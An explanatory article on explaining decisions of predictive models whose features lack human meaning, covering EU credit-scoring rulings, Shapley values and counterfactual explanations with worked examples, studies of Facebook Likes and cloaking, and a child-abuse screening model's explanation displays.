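# Explaining model decisions built on features with no human meaning

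## What it means for a feature to have no human meaning

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to explain to people why a computer model produced a particular output. Much of the field deals with predictive models, which take a list of numbers about a case (a loan applicant, a patient, a card payment) and return a number about something still unknown, such as the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Each entry on the list is a *feature*, an input variable in the form the model receives. In most such models, a learning algorithm creates the rule for turning features into an output by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes.

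Most explanation methods report which features mattered. That is enough when the reader knows what the features are. A person can check and dispute "your income was too low" but not "feature 212 was too low". Many models use inputs like feature 212, which may be one of several thousand clicks, a ratio that software derived from raw records, or a number from deep inside a neural network.

### From record to decision

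In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025 and describes it in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). According to CDBF, a Swiss commentary service on banking law, an administrative court in Vienna had held that the customer must receive, among other things, the data behind a "factor", the formula that led to the "score", and the concrete values.

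Those items match the stages of almost any such decision. An invented lender, for example, starts from a raw record of every transaction in the applicant's bank account. A developer uses it to compute *engineered features*, which are quantities defined by a rule that people or software chose. One such feature is the number of days in the past 90 on which the balance fell below zero, say 14. Software then fills any gaps in the data and rescales the values, so 14 days may become 1.3, meaning 1.3 standard deviations above the average applicant. Values in this final state are *model-ready features*. The model combines a few hundred of them into a *score* of 0.12, which is an estimated 12% chance of default. The lender refuses everyone above a *threshold* of 0.10, so the *decision* is a refusal.

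The threshold is set by the lender's policy, not by the model. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a lender may grant credit to an applicant who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough. Why the model produced 0.12 and why the lender refused credit are therefore different questions, and an answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. The Austrian customer had reason to ask both. The operator cited insufficient credit standing, but according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good.

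European law draws the line between score and decision less sharply. In 2023 the CJEU ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that computes credit scores and leaves the lending to banks. The court held that scoring itself counts as automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on the score, according to the legal note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the ruling rested on a factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Where a bank follows the score that closely, explaining the score mostly explains the refusal, though the applicant still needs to know the cut-off.

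### Three ways in which features lack meaning

A feature can have a clear meaning and still be useless in an explanation because there are thousands of others like it. For example, a program that sorts documents might have one feature for each word in its vocabulary. Everybody knows what "invoice" means, but no single word affects the decision much, and a complete list of contributions runs to hundreds of small numbers. A reader can understand every line of that list and still not know why the program sorted a document as it did. *Behavioural signals*, which are features recorded from what a person does, such as clicks, Likes and payments, often have the same problem.

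Other features are few enough to list but have no everyday name, because they are the results of calculations. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the logarithm of humidity, which hardly anybody can reason about, although people can reason about humidity itself. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues also worked with security analysts on a model that looked for infected computers, using features such as the randomness of the internet addresses that a machine had tried to reach. The analysts got more from the raw log entries, since their next step was to look up the specific addresses.

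Calculations can gradually remove a feature's human meaning. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a patch of forest at an elevation of 3,179 metres. After standardisation, the elevation becomes 0.784. Principal component analysis, a statistical procedure that replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums of them, then describes the patch by a first component of −1.965. A ranger could use the elevation but could do very little with the component, even though someone with the weights could state exactly what it is.

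For a *learned representation*, or embedding, writing down the formula no longer helps. A neural network that classifies photographs first turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and bases its output on that list. Training fixed how the network computes each number. Nobody decided what the 212th should measure, and people may have no word for what it does measure. All the arithmetic can be inspected, but it consists of millions of multiplications. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) suggests that some explanation methods that seem to fail may in fact reveal something real that people cannot comprehend, and it proposes coining new words for such concepts. Its hypothesis about these failures is hard to test, because people also cannot make sense of the results when a method produces only noise.

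### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution*, the most familiar form of explanation, assigns each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that it is narrow because it splits up one output and does not by itself establish what would happen if somebody changed a feature in the real world.

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a minimal set of inputs that, if changed, would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Under Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition, setting all the features in the set to neutral values must change the decision, and setting only some of them must not.

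A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that a developer fits to the outputs of the complex model and reads in its place. It may approximate the whole model or only its behaviour near a single case. LIME, a widely used method, approximates the model near a single case, usually with a linear formula.

An *example-based explanation* shows past cases that the model treats as similar to the present one. It is attractive for learned representations because it doesn't need feature names, but the reader has to guess how the cases are alike.

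### A calculation with three features

The best-known attribution is the *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper on games with several players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it. The idea is to add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature *i* joins, and average that change over all possible orders:

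$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

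Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a model with three features that is small enough to compute by hand. The feature names used here are invented. A missed loan payment adds 1 point to an applicant's risk score, and so does an overdraft at its limit. A recent fall in income adds nothing alone, but it adds 10 points if the applicant has also missed a payment and another 10 if an overdraft is also at its limit. The lender refuses anyone who scores 1 point or more. An applicant with all three features scores 1 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 22.

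For the fall in income there are four groups to join. Joining an empty group, it adds 0. Joining the missed payment alone, it lifts the score from 1 to 11, and the same holds for the overdraft alone. Joining both, it lifts the score from 2 to 22. The fraction in the formula is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two, so the Shapley value is 0 + 10/6 + 10/6 + 20/3 = 10. Going through the six orders one by one gives the same result for this feature and the values for the other two:

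| Order of joining | Missed payment | Overdraft | Fall in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, overdraft, income | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Payment, income, overdraft | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Overdraft, payment, income | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Overdraft, income, payment | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Income, payment, overdraft | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Income, overdraft, payment | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The values sum to 22, the whole score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that only Shapley values have this property and also meet two other conditions: an absent feature receives zero, and a feature's value never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more.

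The table is misleading as an account of the refusal, though. The fall in income has the largest value, but without it the applicant would still score 2 and be refused. The score drops below 1 only if both the missed payment and the overdraft are removed. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score helps somewhat, giving 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for the overdraft and 0 for income. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a different rule, under which removing either the missed payment or the overdraft would reverse the decision, yields the same three values, so an applicant cannot learn from them whether clearing the overdraft would be enough.

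Without names, feature x1 has a Shapley value of 6, x2 has 6 and x3 has 10. The sum is still 22, and the decision still changes if x1 and x2 both become 0. The numbers are as correct as before, but the applicant learns nothing useful from them. She can't tell whether the lender's data on x1 contain a mistake, whether x2 is something she could put right, or whether x3 is a *proxy*, a feature that predicts well because it stands in for something else, such as her nationality. A surrogate doesn't help either, because the rule "refuse if x1 or x2 is present" is exact but equally uninformative.

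*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) distinguishes evidence from its interpretation. Evidence is anything one can extract from a model's workings, and it has no meaning until somebody interprets it. The attributions for x1, x2 and x3 are evidence in this sense. Zytek and colleagues say more bluntly that models are "only as interpretable as their features", and that includes a plain regression whose coefficients are all visible.

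### Who reads the explanation

Losing feature names affects some people more than others. A developer can look up x3 in the code, and may care only that one column dominates the score. A professional who uses the model to help make decisions, such as a doctor or a fraud analyst, knows the subject well but usually knows little about machine learning. The person affected by the decision often knows neither. An auditor has to judge whether many decisions at once are fair or legal, and may need both the exact features the model receives and a version a lawyer can read.

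Zytek and colleagues sort readers in a similar way and match them to a list of properties that features may need. They call features *interpretable* if they present the model's information in a form the reader can reason about. That form depends on the reader's work. When their team predicted complications after heart surgery, the clinicians were used to reading the original signals and found some averaged measurements harder to interpret, though a layperson would probably prefer the averages.

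### Four tests

An explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it should match what the model computes. This can be measured for a surrogate model. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) trains a model on simulated data, where the true rule is known, and uses LIME to fit linear surrogates around three predictions. The surrogate accounts for 72% of the local variation around a low prediction, 57% around a middling one and 40% around a high one. For the high prediction, it also gives the largest contribution to a noise feature, which has no part in the true rule. Shapley values for the same prediction rank the noise features well below the real ones. The noise features were known in that experiment. Without that knowledge, a reader who recognises the features might still notice an absurd one at the top of the list, but could not do so if they were labelled x1 to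 x12.

Whether the reader can understand the explanation is a separate matter. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a feature as knowing what it means and how it is measured, and seeing why it might be relevant to the outcome. A reader would know what the number of vowels in an applicant's street name means, but not why it might be relevant. The paper's questionnaire, developed with 1,440 participants, measures how well people believe they understand a feature. Their actual understanding can be quite different, so testing whether readers can use the explanation for a task gives stronger evidence.

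The explanation should also *stay the same when somebody recomputes it*, which is hard to achieve with Shapley values. Three features form eight groups and 30 form more than a billion, so software usually works with a sample or a shortcut, and two samples can give different values. The result also depends on what "absent" means. In the loan example, it meant that the trouble had not occurred. For income, one might substitute the average, or the average among people who resemble the applicant in other respects. Sarpong and Commey note that these two choices agree only if the features are independent of each other, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". For a coordinate of a learned representation, it is unclear what "absent" would mean.

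Explanation methods also disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on four datasets and eight models and finds that they often conflict. It also reports a survey of data scientists on how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

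The last test is whether the reader can *act on the explanation or contest the decision*. Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the person affected understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation can be true, clear and stable and still give no guidance. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a patient who learns that he would not have been warned of a heart attack if he were not male. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to explanation. But the CJEU has since ruled in the Austrian case that the customer is entitled to an explanation, and that it must enable her to understand and challenge the automated decision.

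### Meaningful features, or a translation

People who accept this still disagree about the remedy. Some would build models only from features that the explanation's readers understand. The explanation then needs no translation, so no meaning can be lost that way. The usual objection is that such models will predict less well.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested the objection on two public datasets, one for predicting which customers leave a telephone company and one for recognising smokers from medical measurements. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five that people rated most understandable among the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, this replaced serum creatinine and the liver enzyme Gtp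 with age and weight. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was nearly the same for both models (75.3% against 75.4% for the telephone data, 75.5% against 75.4% for the medical data). When participants saw two explanations of the same case, they chose the one with the understandable features 185 times out of 300 for the telephone data and 200 times out of 300 for the medical data, more often than expected by chance. When participants rated each explanation on a questionnaire, the difference was not statistically significant.

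The result is encouraging but narrower than it seems. Both models in each pair had only five features. On the medical data, a model with all 24 features reached 83.1% on the same measure, so cutting to five lowered the score by over seven points, although the choice of which five did not lower it further. The telephone data show no such loss. The datasets had 19 and 24 features, all of which already had names, so the experiment does not show what happens to a model that draws on ten thousand clicks.

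Zytek and colleagues also object that restricting a model to features people already find meaningful prevents it from revealing unexpected patterns, some of which would be worth knowing.

Developers can instead keep the model's features and translate the explanation. Some translations are exact. Software can turn 1.3 back into 14 days below zero, which changes only the unit. Others involve a choice that a developer can abuse. Zytek and colleagues describe a model that raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending if they are black, and a developer who groups race under "socioeconomic factors" in the explanation, which hides its effect. A developer can also translate by fitting a surrogate model directly from the original records to the final score, skipping the engineered features. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* counts the result as a low-fidelity explanation.

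The outcome of the dispute may depend on why the features lack meaning. If a known formula produced them, it is often easy to reverse the formula or choose a plainer feature. A learned representation has no formula worth reversing, so anyone translating it has to find new names for its features or use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Giving up such features can mean giving up the network, and for photographs there is often no existing list of meaningful measurements to replace it with.

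## Facebook Likes: explaining a decision drawn from thousands of small traces

A Facebook Like records a user's approval of a page, which may belong to a singer, a brand, a television programme or a slogan. Each Like is easy to understand, but there are too many to list. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, and many later studies of Likes reuse its data or its method. Their table had a row for each user and a column for each of some 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had Liked something. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they compressed the columns into 100 components with singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, and used these components to predict personal characteristics.

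Likes predict some traits better than others. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, trained models on the Likes of volunteers in the United States. Their gender model correctly ranked a randomly chosen man and woman about 95% of the time, and their model for identifying Democrats ranked such pairs correctly 77% of the time. Personality is harder to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis that found correlations between digital traces and personality ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, reached a correlation of 0.43 for income using Likes and status updates together. Correlations of that size are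 useful to an advertiser with a million users, but the model will still be wrong about many individuals, some of whom will want to know where the inference came from.

### Why the largest weights explain little

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues rebuilt the 2013 procedure with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The 100 components have no names, but that matters little here because each is a weighted sum of Likes. Multiplying the two sets of weights together gives a single weight for every page.

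A list of the pages with the largest weights is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain most individual predictions, because hardly anybody has Liked those pages. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave such lists, and the one for high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) notes that users in the 2013 data had Liked 170 pages on average out of 55,814, so the list has no bearing on most of the people whom the model classed as highly intelligent. Pages with an obvious link to the trait don't explain most predictions either. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the 2013 model predicted to be homosexual had Liked an explicitly gay page such as "Being Gay".

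A page's importance therefore depends on both its weight and its coverage, the number of users who Liked it. Suppose that, out of 10,000 users, 10 Liked a page with a weight of 3 and 1,000 Liked a page with a weight of 0.5. The first page adds a total of 30 points to users' scores and the second adds 500, so a list sorted by weight puts them in the wrong order.

Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, corrected for this by explaining the model's decision about each person separately, once with Shapley values and once with counterfactual explanations, and then adding up each feature's share over everybody. Their data were browsing histories, which have the same structure as Likes, with several million features, one per web address. A luxury retailer's model used these histories to pick people to advertise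 to. To compare the lists, they kept only the top features on each, set all the others to zero, and counted how many people the model still scored above its threshold. With either corrected list, the count was about twice as high as with the list of largest weights. Ebay.com ranked 17th by weight and first by the counterfactual method, which gave it a share of the explanation about 40 times larger.

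The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because a test that counts people will favour lists that take coverage into account. The comparison also did not involve asking anyone what they had learned from the lists. But the result is still a reason not to sort by weight. Sorting by coverage alone is no more helpful to a reader, since that list begins with answers.com, which people visit for all sorts of reasons.

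Developers could avoid the problem by training the model on far fewer pages, but with behavioural data this usually reduces accuracy. Ramon and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 behavioural datasets in which many features each contributed to the predictions. Even with the best general list, a user can't tell which of her own Likes the system relied on.

### Searching for a smallest set of Likes

Martens and Provost proposed an answer in 2014 for programs that sort documents into categories. Their counterfactual explanation lists as few words as possible whose removal would change the program's decision. When the features are Likes instead of words, removing a Like means changing its 1 to a 0. The search only has to consider pages the user has Liked, which cuts tens of thousands of features to a few dozen or a few hundred.

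For example, an invented user has Liked five pages, A to E, with weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. These add up to a score of 1.9, and the system targets anyone who scores 0.7 or more.

1. The program removes each Like on its own. Without A the score is 1.0, without B 1.2, without C 1.5 and without D 1.7. Removing E, which counted against targeting, raises it to 2.2. No single removal is enough.
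2. The program keeps the removal that lowered the score most, which is A, and tries every second Like alongside it.
3. Without A and B the score is 0.3, and the system would no longer target her. The explanation is {A, B}.
4. If no pair had worked, the program would have extended the most promising set by a third Like, and so on.

For a linear model like this one, the method always finds the smallest possible set. Removing a group of Likes lowers the score by the sum of their weights, so if removing the two Likes with the largest weights is not enough, removing any other pair won't be either.

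The alternative is to check every combination, which soon becomes impossible. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tried it on a model that predicted people's gender from the films they had watched. For one user with 34 films, the smallest explanation contained six. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose six films from 34, and the full search took nearly two hours. For another user, with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after trying the groups of four. The step-by-step search needs only 189 trials to find a set of six among 34 films, if it never has to go back and extend an earlier set.

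Ramon and colleagues also ran the search on Facebook data covering 386,321 users and 122,924 pages, where the models again predicted gender. With logistic regression, the search found an explanation of at most 30 Likes for 96% of the users they tested. The median explanation had three Likes, compared with eight when Likes were removed at random, and took about a tenth of a second to find.

When a neural network replaced logistic regression, the search succeeded for only 70% of users. It can fail because, in some non-linear models, removing any single Like leaves the score unchanged, so the program has no basis for choosing which Like to try next. It picks one at random and may reach its limit of 50 rounds before it finds a set that changes the decision. Ranking the Likes with LIME first, then removing them from the top until the decision changed, succeeded for 93% of users. The idea of a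 smallest set applies to any model, but finding one quickly is certain only for simple models.

### A user with 64 Likes

In the second of three case studies, Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared this kind of explanation with Shapley values on a larger sample. They had data on 587,745 Facebook users in the United States and kept the 10,822 pages with at least 1,000 Likes. They imagined a firm with a product for people over 50. Many users don't state their age, so the firm trains a logistic regression to predict from their Likes whether they are over 50, and advertises to the 1% with the highest scores. In this sample, those were the users with a predicted probability above 41.1%.

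One of the people whom the system would target was 34 years old. He or she had Liked 64 pages, and the model put the chance of being over 50 at 42%. To explain the decision with Shapley values, one could show the user the three pages with the largest values. With 64 Likes, the SHAP software has to estimate the values from a sample, in this case of 4,100 groups. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran it five times:

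| Run | Largest value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elvis Presley (0.145) | Bruce Springsteen (0.130) | Paul McCartney (0.127) |
| 2 | Paul McCartney (0.147) | William Shakespeare (0.132) | Brain Pickings (0.132) |
| 3 | Paul McCartney (0.182) | Neil Young (0.168) | The Hobbit (0.142) |
| 4 | Paul McCartney (0.154) | Elvis Presley (0.143) | Leonard Cohen (0.136) |
| 5 | Elvis Presley (0.158) | Paul McCartney (0.149) | Bruce Springsteen (0.130) |

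Eight different pages appear in the table, and only Paul McCartney appears in every row. The user and the model were the same in every run. The top three became stable only when the sample was eight times larger, which raised the time to compute a single explanation from 3 seconds to 21.

The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and gives the same result every time. It found several explanations, each a single Like. The system would not have targeted this user if any one of their Likes for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or Brain Pickings, a literary blog, had been missing. Removing one Like was enough because the user's probability was 42%, just above the threshold of 41.1%. Someone with a probability of 80% would have had to lose more Likes.

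To see whether this user was unusual, Fernández-Loría and colleagues randomly chose 500 users whom the system would target. They ran SHAP five times for each user and counted the pages that made the top three in all five runs. The count fell as the number of Likes rose, and users with the most Likes usually had just one such page. The SHAP runs took about an hour, while finding one counterfactual explanation for each of the 500 users took 15 seconds. Counterfactual explanations got longer as the number of Likes rose, but they stayed short.

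The experiment is strong evidence against showing people a top three computed with SHAP's usual sample size, but weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves. Fernández-Loría and colleagues computed the values for the yes-or-no decision, and with a linear model their exact order can be found without sampling. If adding a page with a small weight to some group of Likes lifts the score over the threshold, adding a page with a larger weight to the same group will too, so the page with the larger weight can never have the smaller Shapley value. The software did not use this shortcut because it treats every model as a black box. Neural networks have no such shortcut, so the instability would be harder to avoid.

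There is also some evidence that the two approaches agree in the aggregate. In the browsing data, Moeyersoms and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the lists they built from Shapley values and from counterfactuals. A firm that wants to know which pages drive its model overall could use either, but the choice matters more to someone asking about a single decision.

### What a true counterfactual leaves open

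Suppose the 34-year-old reads, "You would not have seen this advertisement if you had not Liked Brain Pickings." The statement is true, and anyone with access to the system can verify it by deleting the Like and rerunning the model, but it does not explain how Liking a literary blog relates to being over 50.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use their explanations to identify which data caused the system's decision, and do not claim to show what causes what outside the system. For each page, the model has only a weight, which the learning algorithm fitted to past users. Readers will readily explain the weight for Paul McCartney by assuming that his fans are older, but most people can't think of a reason why "Curly Fries" would be linked to intelligence. The McCartney explanation may well be right, but it is plausible because of what readers know about pop music, and the counterfactual would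 be the same if it were wrong. Checking it would require going back to the data to see how many older users had Liked the page and what else they had Liked. Even then the weight could mislead, because when two singers share many fans, the weight of each singer's page depends on whether the other's is in the model.

The statement also describes the effect of deleting a record, not what the model would decide about a different person. Moeyersoms and colleagues point out that it holds all the other features fixed. Someone who had never cared for Paul McCartney would probably not have Liked Neil Young either, and the model's decision about that person might be quite different.

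The invented user with five Likes had three explanations: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. Removing either of the last two sets leaves a score of 0.6. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of Likes. Critics of the approach see this as a defect, since people want one simple answer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a developer can rank the explanations by how useful they are and show the best one. They adapted the search to do this by giving every Like a penalty and looking first for the removals that lower the score most per unit of penalty.

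In their demonstration, the search gave obscure pages a higher penalty because a reader is less likely to know them. For one user, the original search had returned "The Hollywood Gossip" and a page that asked people to press Like if they had lost a loved one. With the new penalties, it returned "Pink Floyd", "Dancing With The Stars", "The Ellen DeGeneres Show" and "American Idol". Both explanations are correct, but the second is longer, easier to recognise, and leaves out the page about bereavement. The penalties were based only on popularity, but a firm could use the same mechanism to hide embarrassing reasons, and every explanation it gave would still pass a check. An auditor would need to see the penalty settings or the other explanations, and a search that stops early may not have found them all.

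### Grouping Likes into metafeatures

A list of single pages, like "Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen", also leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. An explanation can state the pattern by using *metafeatures*, which are groups of fine-grained features treated as one, such as all the pages about country music. Ramon and colleagues (2021) use metafeatures to explain a whole model with a short set of rules. The model still uses single Likes, so it loses no accuracy.

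People can draw up the groups by hand, or software can derive them from the data. For the second option, Ramon and colleagues mainly use non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the large table $X$ of users and pages by the product of two smaller tables:

$$X \approx L R$$

For $k$ groups, $L$ has a row for each user and $k$ columns, and $R$ has $k$ rows and a column for each page. No entry in either table may be negative. Pages that the same people tend to Like end up with large entries in the same row of $R$. Each page then goes into the one group where its entry is largest, and a user's value for a group is the share of their Likes that fall into it. Finally, a learning algorithm fits a small decision tree to these shares, as a surrogate for the original model.

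The groups come without names, so a person has to name each one by looking at the pages with the largest entries. Goethals and colleagues built 50 groups. One had "Sarah Palin", "Fox News" and "Mitt Romney" among its top ten pages, and another had "The Bible" and "Jesus Daily", so they read the two as right-wing politics and Christianity. Those readings seem safe. But the 115,326 pages average about 2,300 per group, so the top ten may be a poor guide to the rest. Since every page must belong to exactly one group, some will be in a group that fits them poorly, though better than any other.

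Ramon and colleagues compared trees built on metafeatures with trees built on single features, using nine datasets of behaviour and text. They limited both kinds of tree to 32 rules with at most five conditions each. Within those limits, the metafeature rules were more faithful to the original model. The metafeature tree agreed with the model more often on eight of the nine datasets, and its agreement was six percentage points higher on average across all nine.

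One of the datasets held the Likes of 6,733 people in Flanders, which the model used to predict gender. A tree built on single pages agreed with the model for 75% of users, and a tree built on 70 metafeatures agreed for 82%. But the model gave the same answer for roughly 68% of users, so always guessing that answer would have matched it 68% of the time. The metafeature tree closed somewhat less than half of the gap between that baseline and full agreement.

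To test stability, Ramon and colleagues built a tree from each of ten random resamples of the training data and measured how much the features used by the trees overlapped. Metafeatures gave more stable trees than single features on five datasets and less stable ones on four, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the Flemish data the overlap was 12% for single pages and 19% for the 70 metafeatures, so trees from two resamples would have given a reader largely different rules. Fifty ready-made page categories reached 50%, with a faithfulness of 78%. Fewer, broader groups generally gave more stable rules, but faithfulness tended to rise with the number of groups up to a point, so a developer has to trade some of one for the other.

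Ramon and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the derived groups would make sense to people. They also found that, on data from a Czech dating site, a small tree predicted users' gender more accurately than the full model it was supposed to explain. In such a case, they write, it may not help to build a complex model and explain it afterwards.

### Hiding Likes from the model

If a few Likes determined the decision, a user who dislikes the inference could ask the platform to ignore them. Chen and colleagues call this *cloaking*. The Like stays on the user's profile, but the model treats it as absent. They measured how much a user would have to hide, using data on 164,883 people in the United States and 23 traits, including religion, drug use and sexual orientation. For each trait, they assumed that a firm targets the 10% of users with the highest scores, then removed each targeted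 user's Likes in order of their effect on the score until it fell below the cut-off.

Users had to hide an average of 7.5 Likes out of 200 or more, ranging from about three for "lesbian" to almost 14 for "single". Those the model had misclassified had to hide fewer on average than those it had classified correctly, 5.6 against 9.9. The gap was much wider for "Muslim", where non-Muslims misclassified as Muslim had to hide about three Likes and actual Muslims about 28. This is probably because people who have a trait tend to show it through many Likes. Hiding therefore takes the most effort for the people who may have the most to fear from the inference.

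These figures depend on the firm's choice of model. When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each Like as separate evidence, the average rose from 7.5 to 51, and for "female" it exceeded 300. Someone who Likes a band, its singer and its latest album has revealed one taste, but naive Bayes counts it three times, so the user must hide all three Likes. Naive Bayes predicted only slightly less well than logistic regression, so a firm could use it to make hiding Likes impractical without forbidding it or losing much predictive performance.

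Chen and colleagues kept each model fixed while users hid their Likes. That is reasonable if only one person hides Likes, since one person's data hardly affects the weights. If many people did, and the firm retrained its model on what remained, the learning algorithm would probably move weight to other pages that the same people Like. The published numbers don't cover that case and are probably too optimistic for it.

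Goethals and colleagues tested a related weakness, that hiding Likes may stop working as users add new ones. Their data had no dates, so they simulated time by setting aside a random half of each person's Likes. For each user the model would target, they hid the Likes in that user's counterfactual explanation, then gradually put back the half they had set aside. In their example, the model classed a user they call John as a Republican based on 88 Likes. Hiding two of them, "Conservative" and the restaurant chain "Chick-fil-A", lowered his score from 0.161 to 0.140, just under the threshold of 0.148. By the time he had 175 Likes, the model classed him as a Republican again, with both pages still hidden.

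The same happened to most users. Of those who had hidden the inference "male", only 58% were still safe from it after 10% of the new Likes were added, and 21.5% after all of them were. Aiming for a lower score at the start, to leave a margin, helped temporarily.

Hiding whole metafeatures protected users for much longer. If a page in the explanation belonged to a group, the platform hid every Like in that group, including later ones. This hid 14 more of John's Likes at the start, and afterwards pages such as "Sarah Palin" were hidden from the model as soon as he Liked them. Among users who had hidden the prediction "male", 87% still had it hidden once their Likes had doubled. Facebook's own page categories worked less well than groups derived from the data, and Goethals and colleagues suspect that labels such as "Public Figure" are too broad to match the pattern the model uses. The simulation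 assumes that people's tastes stay the same, because it draws old and new Likes from the same pool.

John's two Likes were a correct and minimal explanation of one decision on one day, but they gave him little idea of how much else in his record pointed to the same decision, which he needed to know if he wanted the advertisements to stop. The group labels gave him a better idea. However, hiding whole groups of Likes also removes data that other models use, and it reduced the accuracy of personality predictions more than hiding single Likes did. The loss was small in most cases, but a user who enjoys personalised recommendations might notice it.

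## Child-abuse screening: translating 400 engineered features for social workers

Readers may struggle to use a model's features even when people chose each one by hand and described it in English. A risk model for child-abuse referrals in a Colorado county had over 400 such features. It was among the simplest kinds of model, but the social workers who received its scores still found it confusing.

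Child protection agencies in the United States received 4.3 million reports of suspected abuse or neglect in 2018. According to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the agencies investigated 56% of these referrals and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated. Screeners decide which referrals to investigate. If they drop a real case, a child may go on suffering, and a needless investigation can do a family lasting harm. In the Colorado county, a team of screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case.

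The county's model takes 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and court involvement. It predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and software converts the prediction to a score from 1 to 20. The model is a *lasso* regression, a linear model in which a penalty during training pushes many weights to exactly zero.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors for a year. In a practice session, three teams each decided seven to nine past cases. They saw the score but no explanation, and tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their judgement. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

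### What the screeners found helpful

The researchers designed five displays to accompany the score. One listed each feature's contribution to the prediction, computed with SHAP. Another, the "sandbox", let screeners change a few values and see the new score. A third, an example-based explanation, showed similar past cases, but the screeners objected because their profession discourages deciding a case by its similarity to an earlier one.

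The researchers tested the other four displays on 12 data or social scientists and then on 13 screeners. Each participant saw up to seven real case descriptions with changed names, decided whether to investigate, and said which displays had helped. The table gives the share of case analyses in which participants called a display helpful.

| Display | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each feature to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
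| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Typical feature values at each score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Importance of each feature to the model overall | 0% | 0% |

Non-experts said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. The most common reason participants gave for trusting a prediction was that the score agreed with their own intuition.

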